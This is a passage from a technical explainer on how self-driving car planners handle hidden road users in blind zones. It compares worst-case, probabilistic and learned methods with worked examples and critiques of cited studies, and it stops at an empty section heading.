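*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, builds such responses into the plan itself. Every stretch of a candidate plan has to meet two conditions:

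- **Hope:** the stretch is free of collisions if visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a blind zone.
- **Prepare:** from the end of the stretch, the car can still reach a safe state whatever any road user does, seen or hidden.

The planner chooses the plan that works best if its optimistic assumption holds, but it considers only plans that are also prepared for every other case. It also predicts what the car will be able to see at the end of each stretch. If the car gets there and nobody has appeared, the newly visible road must be empty, so the next fallback has less to avoid. The planner checks the first stretch more strictly because the car is about to drive it. That stretch and its fallback must together avoid every place that anyone could reach from now on.

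The software searches for a plan by building a tree of possible speed profiles, with five levels covering the next 5 seconds. It first generates 128 profiles from the car's current state. Half end at different speeds, and half reach the target speed over different lengths of time. The software removes any that fail either condition, sorts the rest into 32 bins by speed and keeps the best-scoring profile in each bin. It then extends each remaining profile in 128 ways, so every later level has up to 4,096 candidates. Without the bins, the number of candidates could grow by a factor of up to 128 at each level.

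The software scores each plan by combining its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt) with the gap between the car's speed and its target speed. The car starts on the remaining plan with the lowest score, and the software searches again 0.2 seconds later. If no plan remains, the car brakes using the fallback that the software has already checked.

### Three ways over a crest

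The simulated test uses the crest from the earlier example, which cuts the car's sensor range to 15 metres. The car starts at 14 m/s on a single lane and aims for 15 m/s, and a stationary vehicle may be waiting just beyond the top. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², after a delay of one 0.2-second planning cycle, so at speed v it needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.2v + v²/(2 × 5)

Setting d to 15 metres gives a top speed of 11.3 m/s, or 41 km/h. At its target speed of 15 m/s, the car would need 25.5 metres to stop. If a stopped vehicle came into view 15 metres ahead, the car would hit it at about 10 m/s.

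The test compares three versions of the planner:

| Version | If the road is clear | If a stopped vehicle is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | Stays close to its target speed | Can't stop in time |
| Adds a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 seconds, then speeds up until the filter steps in again | Stops just in time |
| Plans with hope and prepare | Slows down in advance | Stops in time |

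A safety filter is a separate check that replaces an unsafe plan with emergency braking. It prevents the collision, but the planner still does not account for hidden traffic and keeps planning to drive at 15 m/s. The filter overrides these plans only when the car is about to run out of room to stop, so the car brakes hard even when the road beyond the crest is empty.

The full planner avoids this by planning further ahead. Slowing from 15 to 11.3 m/s takes about 10 metres at full braking, but 49 metres at a gentle 1 m/s². A 5-second plan covers 75 metres at 15 m/s, which leaves room for the gentler braking. This is possible only because the planner is given the shape of the road in advance. Of the three versions, it comes closest to Koopman's careful driver.

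However, the test is one-dimensional. The car can change its speed but can't steer, and everyone else is ahead of it in the same lane, so the test leaves out crossing traffic and people stepping out from the side. The simulation also assumes that the car detects every visible object, so it doesn't cover a car that overlooks a pedestrian in plain sight. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* suggests relaxing that assumption by shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin. The results are graphs of speed and acceleration from a single scenario, with no figures for how much the early slowing delays the car.

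### What the rules ask a car to assume

All of these planners depend on limits that somebody chose, such as 120% of the speed limit for a hidden car or 2 m/s for a hidden pedestrian. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why some limit is necessary. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines safe distances and determines who is to blame for a collision. However carefully a car pulls out past a building into another lane, a hidden car could in theory be coming fast enough to make the move unsafe. According to the paper, driving would be over-defensive and unnatural without a limit on that speed. RSS therefore treats some speeds as unreasonable, and a driver who emerges from a blind zone at such a speed takes the blame.

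Two industry standards require developers to justify their assumptions but don't prescribe values. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, including their top speed, braking and reaction time. A developer still has to explain, for example, why the model assumes a hidden pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s rather than 4. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a van blocks a sensor's view. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such dangers and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

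UN rules are more specific in places. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, from which Koschi and Althoff take many of their limits, requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead. For the simulated car on the crest, that means a maximum of 11.3 m/s. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. But its pedestrian test involves someone crossing in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A child running out from behind an SUV near a school is surely foreseeable, yet neither text specifies what running speed a planner should assume.

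### When a pedestrian breaks the limits

Set-based planning guarantees only what Koschi and Althoff call legal safety. The car won't cause a collision as long as everyone else stays within the assumed limits, but another driver can still run into it.

Koschi and Althoff recorded how often real road users broke those limits during four test drives near Munich in 2019. Vehicles exceeded 120% of the speed limit in only 0.21% of cases, but pedestrians went faster than 2 m/s in 5.83%. They attribute most violations to measurement errors or gaps in the map and other data, though some people did move faster than the software allowed for.

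When a visible pedestrian moves faster than assumed, the software can adapt. It raises the pedestrian's limit to the measured speed plus a margin, which enlarges the reachable set and leaves the car less room. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the same researchers, likewise drops an assumption for any road user seen to violate it. Neither correction is possible for a hidden pedestrian, because the car has to choose its speed based on the assumed limit before its sensors can measure how fast a child is running.

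For example, suppose the car passes a row of parked vans with 2 metres to spare and must stop before a hidden pedestrian can enter its path. A pedestrian at 2 m/s takes one second to cross the gap. After the 0.2-second delay, the car has 0.8 seconds to brake, and at 5 m/s² it can lose 4 m/s. It may therefore drive at no more than 4 m/s, or 14 km/h. If a child runs out at 3 m/s instead, the car has a third of a second less to brake. The guarantee then fails and the car could hit the child, but at no more than 6 km/h, because the planner had already limited the car's speed in case a pedestrian was hidden there.

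Raising the assumed speed to 3 m/s would cover this child, but would cut the car's permitted speed to 8 km/h. With only 1 metre to spare, even the original assumption allows 5 km/h, about walking pace. An assumed speed high enough to cover nearly every child would bring traffic on many streets almost to a halt.

The drives near Munich don't show whether a car can make reasonable progress under these rules. Koschi and Althoff report that their software found collision-free paths in all but a few situations, even in heavy traffic, and predicted other road users' possible movements in about 10 milliseconds on average. But they computed the car's paths afterwards, because they didn't yet have approval to let the software drive on public roads. The field of view in those drives was also a 100-by-60-metre rectangle without occlusions, so the phantoms came from its edge and not from behind parked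 vans. They tested occlusion only at a simulated junction.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* warns that complete certainty may be impossible in some places, because a car might be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area. Its method instead lets the designer set a small acceptable probability of collision.

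## Planning with probabilities of hidden traffic

Worst-case planning treats all the hidden road users it considers possible equally. It holds the car back for a child who might be behind an SUV at school drop-off and for a speeding driver who might be behind a truck at four in the morning, although the child is far more likely to be there. Probabilistic planners estimate how likely each hidden road user is and accept a small risk in return for progress.

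### When the car never goes

The car waiting to turn left past a truck needs 51 metres of visibly empty lane but can see only 40. If it can't move sideways, it has to wait until the truck leaves, even if no oncoming car appears for a minute. Busy traffic prolongs the wait because each passing bus hides the lane again, and the car can rely on an earlier observation that the lane was empty for only a few seconds. Two automated vans in opposite left-turn lanes could wait for each other indefinitely because each hides the lane the other needs to see.

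Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Koschi and Althoff's set-based method in a simulator, 500 times in each of five scenarios with a hidden road user. When turning at an obstructed intersection, the car stopped for a blind zone and never moved on in 70% of runs. In a scenario with hidden pedestrians, it got stuck in 97.8%. In the other three, it nearly always got through but took 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as a planner that ignored hidden traffic. It never hit anyone, though it had little chance to in the runs where it got stuck.

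Hesitation can also surprise the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes to a halt for an empty blind zone. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car covers 22.5 metres before braking, so the cars collide even if both brake equally hard. *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas* (Andersson and Hellring, 2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that over-cautious automated cars can cause crashes by behaving unexpectedly, but it gives no rate for such crashes.

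### Choosing an approach speed

A probabilistic planner assigns each phantom road user a probability of being there and a range of likely speeds. For each possible plan, it estimates how likely a collision is and how bad it would be, then weighs that harm against the time the plan takes.

Suppose a car is about to pass 2 metres from a 60-metre row of parked vans. As in the earlier example, it starts braking 0.2 seconds after someone appears and slows at 5 m/s². Of the people who step out, 70% walk at 1 m/s, 25% move at 2 m/s and 5% run at 3 m/s. Someone walking at 1 m/s takes 2 seconds to reach the car's path, and the car can slow by 9 m/s in that time. It can slow by 4 m/s before someone moving at 2 m/s reaches its path, and by only 2.3 m/s before a runner reaches it.

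The planner picks the approach speed v with the lowest cost:

cost(v) = T(v) + w × p × E[u²]

T is the time needed to pass the vans, and p is the probability that someone steps out at the worst moment. E[u²] is the average squared speed at contact if someone does step out, counting a miss as zero. Squaring the speed makes harm rise with the car's kinetic energy. The designer chooses w, which converts harm into seconds of delay. Here w is 1 million, so hitting someone at 8 m/s counts as 64 million seconds of delay, or about two years.

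| Approach speed | Time to pass | Chance of hitting someone who steps out | Cost if p is 1 in 10 million | Cost if p is 1 in 1 million | Cost if p is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 15 s | 5% | 15.0 | 15.1 | **16.4** |
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 7.5 s | 30% | 8.1 | **13.1** | 63.6 |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 5 s | 100% | **7.7** | 32.0 | 274.7 |

The best speed is 12 m/s on the quietest street, 8 m/s on the middle one and 4 m/s on the busiest, perhaps near a school. A worst-case planner that allows for hidden pedestrians moving at up to 2 m/s would choose 4 m/s on all three. But the probabilistic planner's choice depends heavily on its estimate of p. If p is really 1 in 100,000 and the software estimates it at 1 in a million, the car passes the school at 8 m/s instead of 4 m/s.

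### Simplified reachability quantification

One way to estimate the risk is to simulate many possible hidden road users. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) point out in *Risk Assessment and Planning with Bidirectional Reachability for Autonomous Driving* that this takes a lot of computing. Park and colleagues' method, simplified reachability quantification, replaces the simulated road users with a formula.

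As in set-based planning, the software first discards stretches of hidden lane that can't matter. It assumes that each remaining stretch contains one vehicle, which is equally likely to be anywhere along it and to have any constant speed up to a maximum. The software then works out how many of these combinations of position and speed would bring the vehicle to a given point within a set time. For points just past the edge of the view, the amount is

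g(s) = ½ (s₂ − s₁) × (2v − (s − s₁)/T − (s − s₂)/T)

where the hidden stretch runs from s₁ to s₂, s is the point in question, v is the maximum speed and T is the time allowed.

If a vehicle is somewhere in a 20-metre hidden stretch and has a maximum speed of 15 m/s, two-thirds of the combinations of starting position and speed bring it to the edge of the view within 2 seconds. One-third bring it at least 10 metres past the edge, and only 8% bring it at least 20 metres past. A worst-case planner would treat the whole 30 metres past the edge as equally dangerous.

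The software multiplies g by the length of the hidden stretch, since a longer stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle. It also allows for vehicles that drive off-centre in their lane. It handles pedestrians in a similar way, assuming they walk straight towards the nearest point on the route. The result is a risk score, not a true probability. As the score rises, the software lowers the car's speed limit, but only to a minimum above zero. This keeps the car from getting stuck but means it can still hit someone.

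In the simulator, this car never froze. At the obstructed turn it collided in 6% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the planner that ignored hidden traffic. In the pedestrian scenario the rates were 10% and 24%. Every run had a hidden road user on a conflicting route, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving. The paper understates how much collisions increased compared with the worst-case method. Its text gives an increase of 0.4 percentage points, which is the figure for one of the easier scenarios, but the increase was 6 points at the turn and 10 with pedestrians.

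The formula took under 3 milliseconds per calculation, compared with 19 to 40 milliseconds for a method that simulates hidden vehicles. Park and colleagues also used their software to drive a converted minibus on real roads, where it slowed down earlier than expert drivers did.

### Planning on a belief

A risk score describes the present moment, but a car gains information as it edges forward. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) lets the planner account for that future information. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun (2017) explain that the planner can't directly observe the true state of the world, so it keeps a "belief", a probability for every possible state. It then looks for a rule, called a policy, that assigns an action to each belief and maximizes the expected total reward over time.

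Suppose a planner assigns a 20% chance to a pedestrian being behind a bus. The car edges forward, and its sensors show that half of the hidden space is empty. If the pedestrian was equally likely to be in either half, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. A POMDP planner can account for this change in advance, so it can choose to edge forward for the information as well as the progress. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics (2022)* describes a planner that treated a pedestrian's intention to cross as uncertain and gathered information about it when that was worthwhile.

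If the bus still hides the whole space, seeing nobody shouldn't much reduce the estimated probability that a pedestrian is there. The planner in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tracks a set of imagined pedestrians and predicts how each one moves. When an imagined pedestrian should have walked into view but the sensors detect nobody, the planner lowers the probability of that possibility. In one simulation, the estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The fix is to return each imagined pedestrian to its starting point for as long as that point stays hidden.

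The car's starting belief that a bus is hiding a pedestrian matters even more. In simulations with five kinds of pedestrian behaviour, the car collided in 75% of runs when this belief started at zero, 29.3% at 0.2 and 5.3% at 0.8. The average time to pass rose from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. Since all five behaviours involved someone stepping into the road, the tests were bound to favour a high starting belief. On a street where most buses hide nobody, a high starting belief would mostly cause delay.

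POMDP planners also handle rare events poorly. They cannot check every possible future, so most sample some. If a hidden car is present in 1 future out of 10,000 and the planner samples 1,000, about 90% of its plans will not account for that car. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* raises this objection and adds that such planners have trouble producing smooth driving.

Chen and colleagues partly address it by making a fixed share of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, freeze or turn back. With a starting belief of 0.8, raising that share from zero to 80% cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3%. The higher share deliberately overestimates unusual behaviour, so the planner drives more safely even though its probabilities are less accurate.

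### A learned risk map

In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate where hidden traffic is dangerous. Recorded driving contains few encounters with hidden vehicles, so they add vehicles at random positions and speeds to hidden lanes in 1,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. A diffusion model trained on real traffic then generates realistic movements for these vehicles, while a second objective steers them towards conflicts with other traffic and keeps them near the road.

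The software uses these scenes to build a map of two kinds of risk. Flow risk is high where many predicted paths run, and collision risk is high where they meet the ego vehicle's path. The network learns to predict the combined risk at points along the ego vehicle's route, using only the road map and the outline of the visible area. The planner multiplies the risk at each point by the square of the car's speed, which penalizes fast driving through risky places.

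When the ego vehicle turns left at an obstructed intersection, the map shows that the main danger is hidden oncoming cars that are also turning left. At a T-junction, it marks both the hidden part of the main road and the side road. In another left-turn scene, two cars cross the junction one behind the other, and the first hides the second. The planner slows down before the second car comes into view.

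Jia and colleagues tested five planners on 100 other scenes. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speeds and directions.

| Planner | Shortest time to collision | Time spent under 3 s from a collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 1.6 s | 1.38 |
| Predicts the paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 1.4 s | 1.24 |
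| Simplified reachability quantification | 4.37 s | 1.1 s | 0.30 |
| Risk map trained on recorded scenes only | 4.91 s | 1.0 s | 0.71 |
| Risk map trained with generated scenes | 7.72 s | 0.5 s | 0.68 |

The generated scenes clearly help, since the same network does much worse without them. However, simplified reachability quantification has the lowest risk score, even though the score uses the risk map's own definition of danger. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because it drives slowly. They criticise reachability methods as too cautious but don't report travel times, so readers can't tell whether their planner delays the car less. The tests replayed recorded traffic, which couldn't react to the ego vehicle, and measured how close the vehicle came to a collision rather than whether it collided.

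Another weakness is that the map scores conflicts based on the ego vehicle's planned path. Tan and colleagues argue that a hidden car on a collision course may pose little danger if the ego vehicle can easily avoid it, while a less obvious one may be more dangerous because every possible response has serious drawbacks.

### A limit on the chance of collision

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* doesn't weigh collisions against delay. Its controller keeps the risk below the designer's chosen limit, ε. Let Ψ be the probability that the car will stay safe over the next few seconds, given what it can see. In the paper's main tests, the controller may choose only accelerations that satisfy

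rate of change of Ψ ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

If ε is 10%, Ψ has to stay at or above 0.90. At 0.95 it may fall by no more than 0.01 per second, at 0.90 it must not fall, and at 0.85 it has to rise. Within these limits, the controller picks the acceleration closest to the one the car's ordinary software chose.

The paper proves that if the car starts with a safety probability of at least 1 − ε and always satisfies this condition, the probability never drops below that level. The proof assumes that the car can calculate Ψ correctly, which requires an accurate model of how often pedestrians appear and how they move. The guarantee also covers only a limited time ahead (10 seconds in the tests), so the risk builds up over a journey. A car that took a 5% risk at each of 20 junctions would have a 64% chance of at least one collision.

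The tests simulated one intersection where pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at random moments. With ε at 5% or 10%, the car crossed safely in 98% to 100% of runs. A controller that braked briefly whenever it detected any risk was about as safe but took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long.

Those tests used the same pedestrian model that the controller used to calculate its risks, so they don't show what happens when the model is wrong. They also had only 50 runs for each starting condition. Even if all 50 were safe, the true collision rate could still be nearly 6%, and a real car would need a far lower limit. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a collision.

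### What is known about trained and deployed systems

The same tests included TransFuser, an end-to-end driving network trained to imitate an expert driver. It crossed safely in only 52% to 80% of runs, depending on the starting position and speed. It also slowed down for trees and street lights, perhaps because it mistook them for obstacles. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* suggests that the test scene differed too much from TransFuser's training scenes. TransFuser is a publicly released research model from 2022, so its failures are weak evidence about the robotaxis on the road in 2026.

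Evidence about those robotaxis is hard to find, and the Santa Monica crash filing doesn't describe how the car's planner treated blind zones. Standard safety tests don't yet provide that evidence either. According to Andersson and Hellring, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has crash-avoidance tests in which road users emerge from behind obstacles, but uses them only for cars driven mainly by a human.

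### Moving to see more

A car can sometimes shrink a blind zone by changing its position, as in the earlier example of a left turn past a truck. *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith, 2024) gives a similar case in which a parked car hides the entrance to a crosswalk. From the middle of the lane, the ego vehicle sees the entrance so late that it has to slow down in case someone is waiting there. From the left side of the lane, it sees the entrance earlier and can keep its speed if no one is waiting.

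The software first finds the hidden cells from which someone could reach the car's path. For each position the car could take in its lane, it draws a line to each of these cells and multiplies the chances that each cell along the line is clear. If a line crosses two uncertain cells, with a 90% and a 50% chance of being clear, the car has a 45% chance of seeing the far end. The value of the position is the average chance of seeing those hidden cells.

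Averaging helps on a street with parked cars on both sides. Planners that handle each blind zone separately get conflicting instructions, because moving away from one row of cars means moving towards the other. A single map shows which position reveals the most overall. But the method assumes the scene is static, so a passing bus can block the view it predicted.

Moving sideways has drawbacks too, since a car on the left of its lane is closer to oncoming traffic. Park and colleagues adjust only the speed, arguing that expert drivers rarely change their path at blind intersections or beside parked cars. But slowing down can delay detection. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, the planner that braked early for a possible hidden car detected the real one slightly later than a planner that hadn't, because it was further from the junction.

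### Watching how other drivers behave

Other drivers can often see into the ego vehicle's blind zone, and their behaviour gives clues about what is there. *People as Sensors* (2017) uses this idea to detect a pedestrian hidden behind another car. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extends it to several drivers at once. In one of its examples, the ego vehicle is trying to turn right, but a car waiting to turn left blocks its view of oncoming traffic. The waiting driver has probably stopped for something, which suggests that the hidden area is occupied.

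A car moving at a steady speed is harder to interpret, because it may have an empty road ahead or be following other traffic. Itkina and colleagues therefore train a network to turn one second of a driver's movement into several possible maps of the space ahead, each with a probability. They then combine the maps from all visible drivers and use the result only where the ego vehicle's sensors cannot see. On recordings from a real intersection without traffic lights, this method worked better than earlier ones that gave one map for each type of behaviour.

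Combining evidence from several drivers can make the software too confident. If two drivers' behaviour each suggests an 80% chance that a spot is occupied, the method's formula combines these into about 92%. This is reasonable if each driver saw the spot independently, but if the second driver braked only because the first did, the software has counted the same evidence twice.

Wrongly inferring from another driver's behavior that a hidden area is clear is more dangerous than wrongly inferring that it is occupied. A car that slows because another driver braked for no reason loses a few seconds, but one that speeds up because another driver seemed relaxed may hit a child whom that driver hadn't noticed either.

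### Guarantees against probabilities

None of these planners uses measurements of how often people are hidden at a particular place. Park and colleagues spread their phantoms evenly because they have no better information, and the other methods use chosen values or generated traffic. Chen and colleagues propose using a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, to set the starting belief, for example by raising it when a bus stops at a crosswalk. Chahe and colleagues found that small vision-language models trained on hidden road users relevant to the car's plan did better than much larger ones without that training. Recognising a dangerous scene is still easier than estimating whether the chance of a hidden child is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

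Those who favor safety guarantees see this as a reason not to rely on probabilities. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* argues that a planned path must provably avoid any hidden road user who follows the rules, however unlikely it is that one is there.

Defenders of probabilities can reply that guarantees also rest on guesses. A planner that assumes pedestrians never exceed 2 m/s in effect gives faster ones a probability of zero. A guarantee can also fail when the planner's model of how the car itself moves is inaccurate. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* attributes a reachability-based planner's collisions, which occurred in 6% to 18% of test runs, to this problem.

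Errors in assumed speed limits are easier to discover than errors in the probabilities of very rare events, which could go unnoticed for millions of trips. Koschi and Althoff needed only four drives near Munich to count how often pedestrians exceeded the limit assumed for them.

The two approaches can work together. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* proposes weighting several possible futures by learned probabilities while requiring a safe fallback whatever happens. A planner would then use the probabilities only to choose among safe plans. This doesn't help the car stuck behind the truck, which has no safe plan for turning. It has to accept some risk, keep waiting or find out what is in the lane.

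## How a vehicle maps its blind zones and ranks their risk

Before a car requests data about a hidden lane from a nearby vehicle, its software has to identify which areas its sensors can't observe and which of those areas matter to its next move. *SRA-CP* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for each step. Its map of blind zones is simple and quick to compute. Its risk score is much weaker, and in a left turn it can rank a parked car as a higher risk than an oncoming one.

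### From laser points to a map

The software places the points from one lidar sweep in a bird's-eye-view grid, ignoring any outside a chosen height range. It then converts the density of points in each cell into an occupancy, o, between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).

Next, it draws a straight ray from the sensor to each cell and calculates how much of the line of sight gets through. This share is the transmittance, T:

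T = exp(−∫ λ o ds)

Here s is the distance along the ray, and λ sets how strongly occupied ground blocks the view. The same equation describes light fading as it passes through murky water. The occlusion probability is 1 − T, except in cells beyond the sensor's range or outside its field of view, where it is set to 1.

Suppose λ is 2 per metre and a ray crosses 2 metres of solid truck with an occupancy of 0.9. The exponent is 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.6, so T is 0.03 and the occlusion probability is 0.97. A sparse hedge of the same depth, with an occupancy of 0.2, gives an occlusion probability of 0.55. A second identical hedge further along the ray raises it to 0.80.

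The software marks a cell as hidden if its occlusion probability is above a threshold. The ground behind one hedge counts as hidden with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.6.

A map based on a single sweep flickers, so the software lines up the last few maps with the car's current position. It marks a cell as part of the blind zone only if the cell was hidden in a large enough share of them. With five maps and a threshold of one half, the cell must be hidden in at least three. At 10 sweeps per second, ground that a bus has just covered joins the blind zone on the third sweep that misses it, 0.2 seconds after the first. The smoothed map doesn't track whether anyone has had time to enter the hidden ground, unlike the memory that *Foresee the Unseen* gives a planner.

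Liu and colleagues give no values for λ or the thresholds, and λ is hard to choose. Lidar pulses bounce off the first surface they meet, so the back of a truck may fill only a thin strip of cells while the cells inside the truck stay empty. If the strip is 40 centimetres deep, the cell width that the paper's detector uses, the occlusion probability behind the truck drops from 0.97 to 0.51, which is lower than behind the hedge. Raising λ to 10 restores the probability behind the truck to 0.97 but raises it behind the hedge to 0.98. Smoothing the points across neighbouring cells should help, but distance adds another error, because the same surface returns about a quarter as many points at twice the range. This can cut its occupancy from 0.9 to 0.44.

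The map is also flat. Each cell is either hidden or visible, so the map can't show that a roof-mounted lidar would detect an adult behind a low wall but miss a child.

### Testing the risk score on a left turn

To pick out the risky parts of the map, Liu and colleagues train a neural network on scenes in which every road user already has a risk score, known as a label. The scenes come from OPV2V, a set of simulated drives in which the position and speed of every car are known. The label is

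R = 0.5 × (distance score) + 0.3 × (speed score) + 0.2 × (intersection score)

The distance score is 1 right next to the ego vehicle and falls exponentially with distance. The speed score is the difference between the road user's speed and the ego vehicle's, divided by the largest such difference in the scene. The intersection score falls exponentially with distance from the centre of the nearest intersection. Liu and colleagues chose the weights by trial and with expert advice.

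Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a left turn at 10 m/s, 25 metres from the middle of the junction. A parked car stands 10 metres ahead at the side of the road. A hidden car is coming the other way at 15 m/s, 60 metres from the ego vehicle. The paper doesn't give the decay rates, so this example uses 0.05 per metre for both, which halves a score about every 14 metres.

| | Parked car | Hidden oncoming car |
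|---|---|---|
| Distance score | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Speed score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Intersection score | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Risk label | **0.70** | **0.21** |

The oncoming car will reach the middle of the junction in 2.3 seconds and the ego vehicle in 2.5, so they are on course to collide. Yet the parked car has the higher label, and would have it whatever the decay rates, because it scores higher on all three parts.

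The speed score is the oddest of them because the notation table in *SRA-CP* defines v as a speed without direction. The oncoming car's speed therefore differs from the ego vehicle's by only 5 m/s, although the gap between them is closing at 25 m/s. The code may take direction into account, but even then the parked car ranks higher, with 0.52 to the oncoming car's 0.36. The oncoming car would rank higher only if the distance and intersection scores took more than about 85 metres to halve.

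Liu and colleagues also used expert knowledge to refine the labels, particularly at intersections, so the final labels may be better than the formula's. The network receives the ego vehicle's planned path and speed. But the formula gives the same label whether the vehicle is about to turn left, turn right or go straight, so training on the formula's labels doesn't teach the network to use the path.

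### Path, timing and the missing road user

Two road users collide only if they are in the same place at the same time. Suppose the ego vehicle will be crossing the oncoming lane between 2 and 3.5 seconds from now. A car travelling at 15 m/s will reach the crossing point during that time only if it is now 30 to 52 metres away, and a car at 10 m/s only if it is 20 to 35 metres away. At these speeds, a car in the nearest 20 metres of hidden lane will already have passed, so that stretch is the least worrying, even though a score based on distance ranks it highest.

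If the ego vehicle goes straight instead, a car that stays in the oncoming lane never crosses its path. A useful risk score therefore has to change with the vehicle's plan, even if the scene stays the same.

Timing also determines whether information about the blind zone would help. A warning about a conflict 0.3 seconds away arrives too late for the car to do much, while a hidden road user 10 seconds away will often come into view anyway. Between those extremes, the score should be higher if the car cannot easily avoid a collision, as Tan and colleagues argue for hidden vehicles. It should also reflect the likelihood that someone is there. Some measures, such as Risk of Tracking Loss, also add up the danger over the whole time a road user stays hidden.

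A more basic problem is that the ego vehicle can't calculate the risk label of a road user it hasn't detected, because the formula needs that road user's position and speed. The simulator supplies both during training. On the road, the ego vehicle in *SRA-CP* calculates risks for its connected neighbours, which broadcast their positions and speeds, so it already knows where they are even when they are hidden. It gets no such broadcast from a child or an older car without a radio.

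In this design, another vehicle that can see the child calculates the risk only after the ego vehicle asks for help. The ego vehicle therefore needs a risk score for the hidden space itself to decide whether to ask.

### A phantom in each blind zone

Zheng, Ye and Yang, in *Planning-oriented Cooperative Perception among Heterogeneous Vehicles*, avoid this problem by using the phantom road users of worst-case planning. Their software, Scout, takes one blind zone at a time and places a phantom at the edge nearest the ego vehicle's planned path. The phantom heads for that path by the quickest route, with some random variation in speed and direction. Scout then measures how much the phantom increases the plan's risk.

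It first converts the time to the nearest collision, T seconds, into a cost:

c = 1 − min(1, T/3)

A collision 1 second away has a risk score of 0.67, and one 3 or more seconds away scores 0. Scout predicts many possible futures using only visible traffic, and finds the score that 99% of them stay below. It then repeats the predictions with the phantom added. The blind zone's "Priority Index" is roughly the average amount by which the phantom raises the score above that 99% level.

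Suppose the cost from visible traffic alone is 0.1. A phantom behind a truck raises the cost to 0.7 in 80% of the predicted futures and makes no difference in the rest, so its index is about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A phantom behind a parked van raises the cost to 0.2 in every predicted future, so its index is 0.10. The ego vehicle should request data on the space behind the truck first.

Zheng and colleagues tested this ranking in simulation against one based on Park and colleagues' simplified reachability quantification. In both cases, the ego vehicle requested raw lidar data for the highest-ranked areas. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means the car always completes the manoeuvre as quickly as an expert driver who knows where everyone is. In unprotected left turns, Scout scored 0.73, the reachability ranking 0.60, and a car without shared data 0.42. Requesting everything from every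 neighbour scored 0.75, but only because the simulator paused its clock while the data arrived.

Zheng and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the index that should hold with 90% confidence, and they use it to rank blind zones, but they take too few samples for the bound to be informative. With 1,000 samples, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, but only 1% of the samples lie above the 99% level. The true level could be anywhere up to the maximum cost, so the guaranteed index falls to zero. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 15,000 samples. The simulated results suggest that the ranking is still useful, but it lacks the 90% guarantee.

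The calculation took 0.36 seconds on average on a desktop workstation. That is more than half the time available to warn the hatchback at 50 km/h in the food-truck example. Zheng and colleagues expect the computers in automated vehicles to be much faster, and the software can assess several blind zones at once.

A harder problem is that Scout scores each blind zone as if someone were in it. It gives a hidden school gate and a hidden depot gate the same score if they have the same shape and position, even at drop-off time. Multiplying the index by the probability that someone is present would fix this, if the planner had a good estimate of that probability.

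### Judging the scene in words

*Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, using a vision-language model's general knowledge of traffic to decide which blind zones affect the car's intended manoeuvre. Such models are poor at judging positions from an image, and Ma and colleagues note that spatial errors in earlier systems often exceeded 50%. A conventional detector therefore first finds the objects in the front camera's image.

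The software then turns the detector's numbers into words. An object that fills more than 30% of the image is "large", and one that fills less than 5% is "small". The software also assigns each object to one of six named regions. The model then determines whether each object creates a blind zone and on which side. After that, it uses the driver's intention, such as "turning left at the intersection", to flag the blind zones that cross the intended path. On a highway, for example, a truck in the next lane hides whatever is beyond it, but this doesn't matter to a car staying in its lane.

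Ma and colleagues report over 80% accuracy in identifying risky blind zones, using data from connected vehicles in real city traffic. That figure doesn't separate false alarms, which only waste a message, from risky blind zones that the model missed. The method also labels each blind zone only as risky or not, without estimating the time to conflict, so it can't rank flagged blind zones by urgency.

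### Scoring what others have already seen

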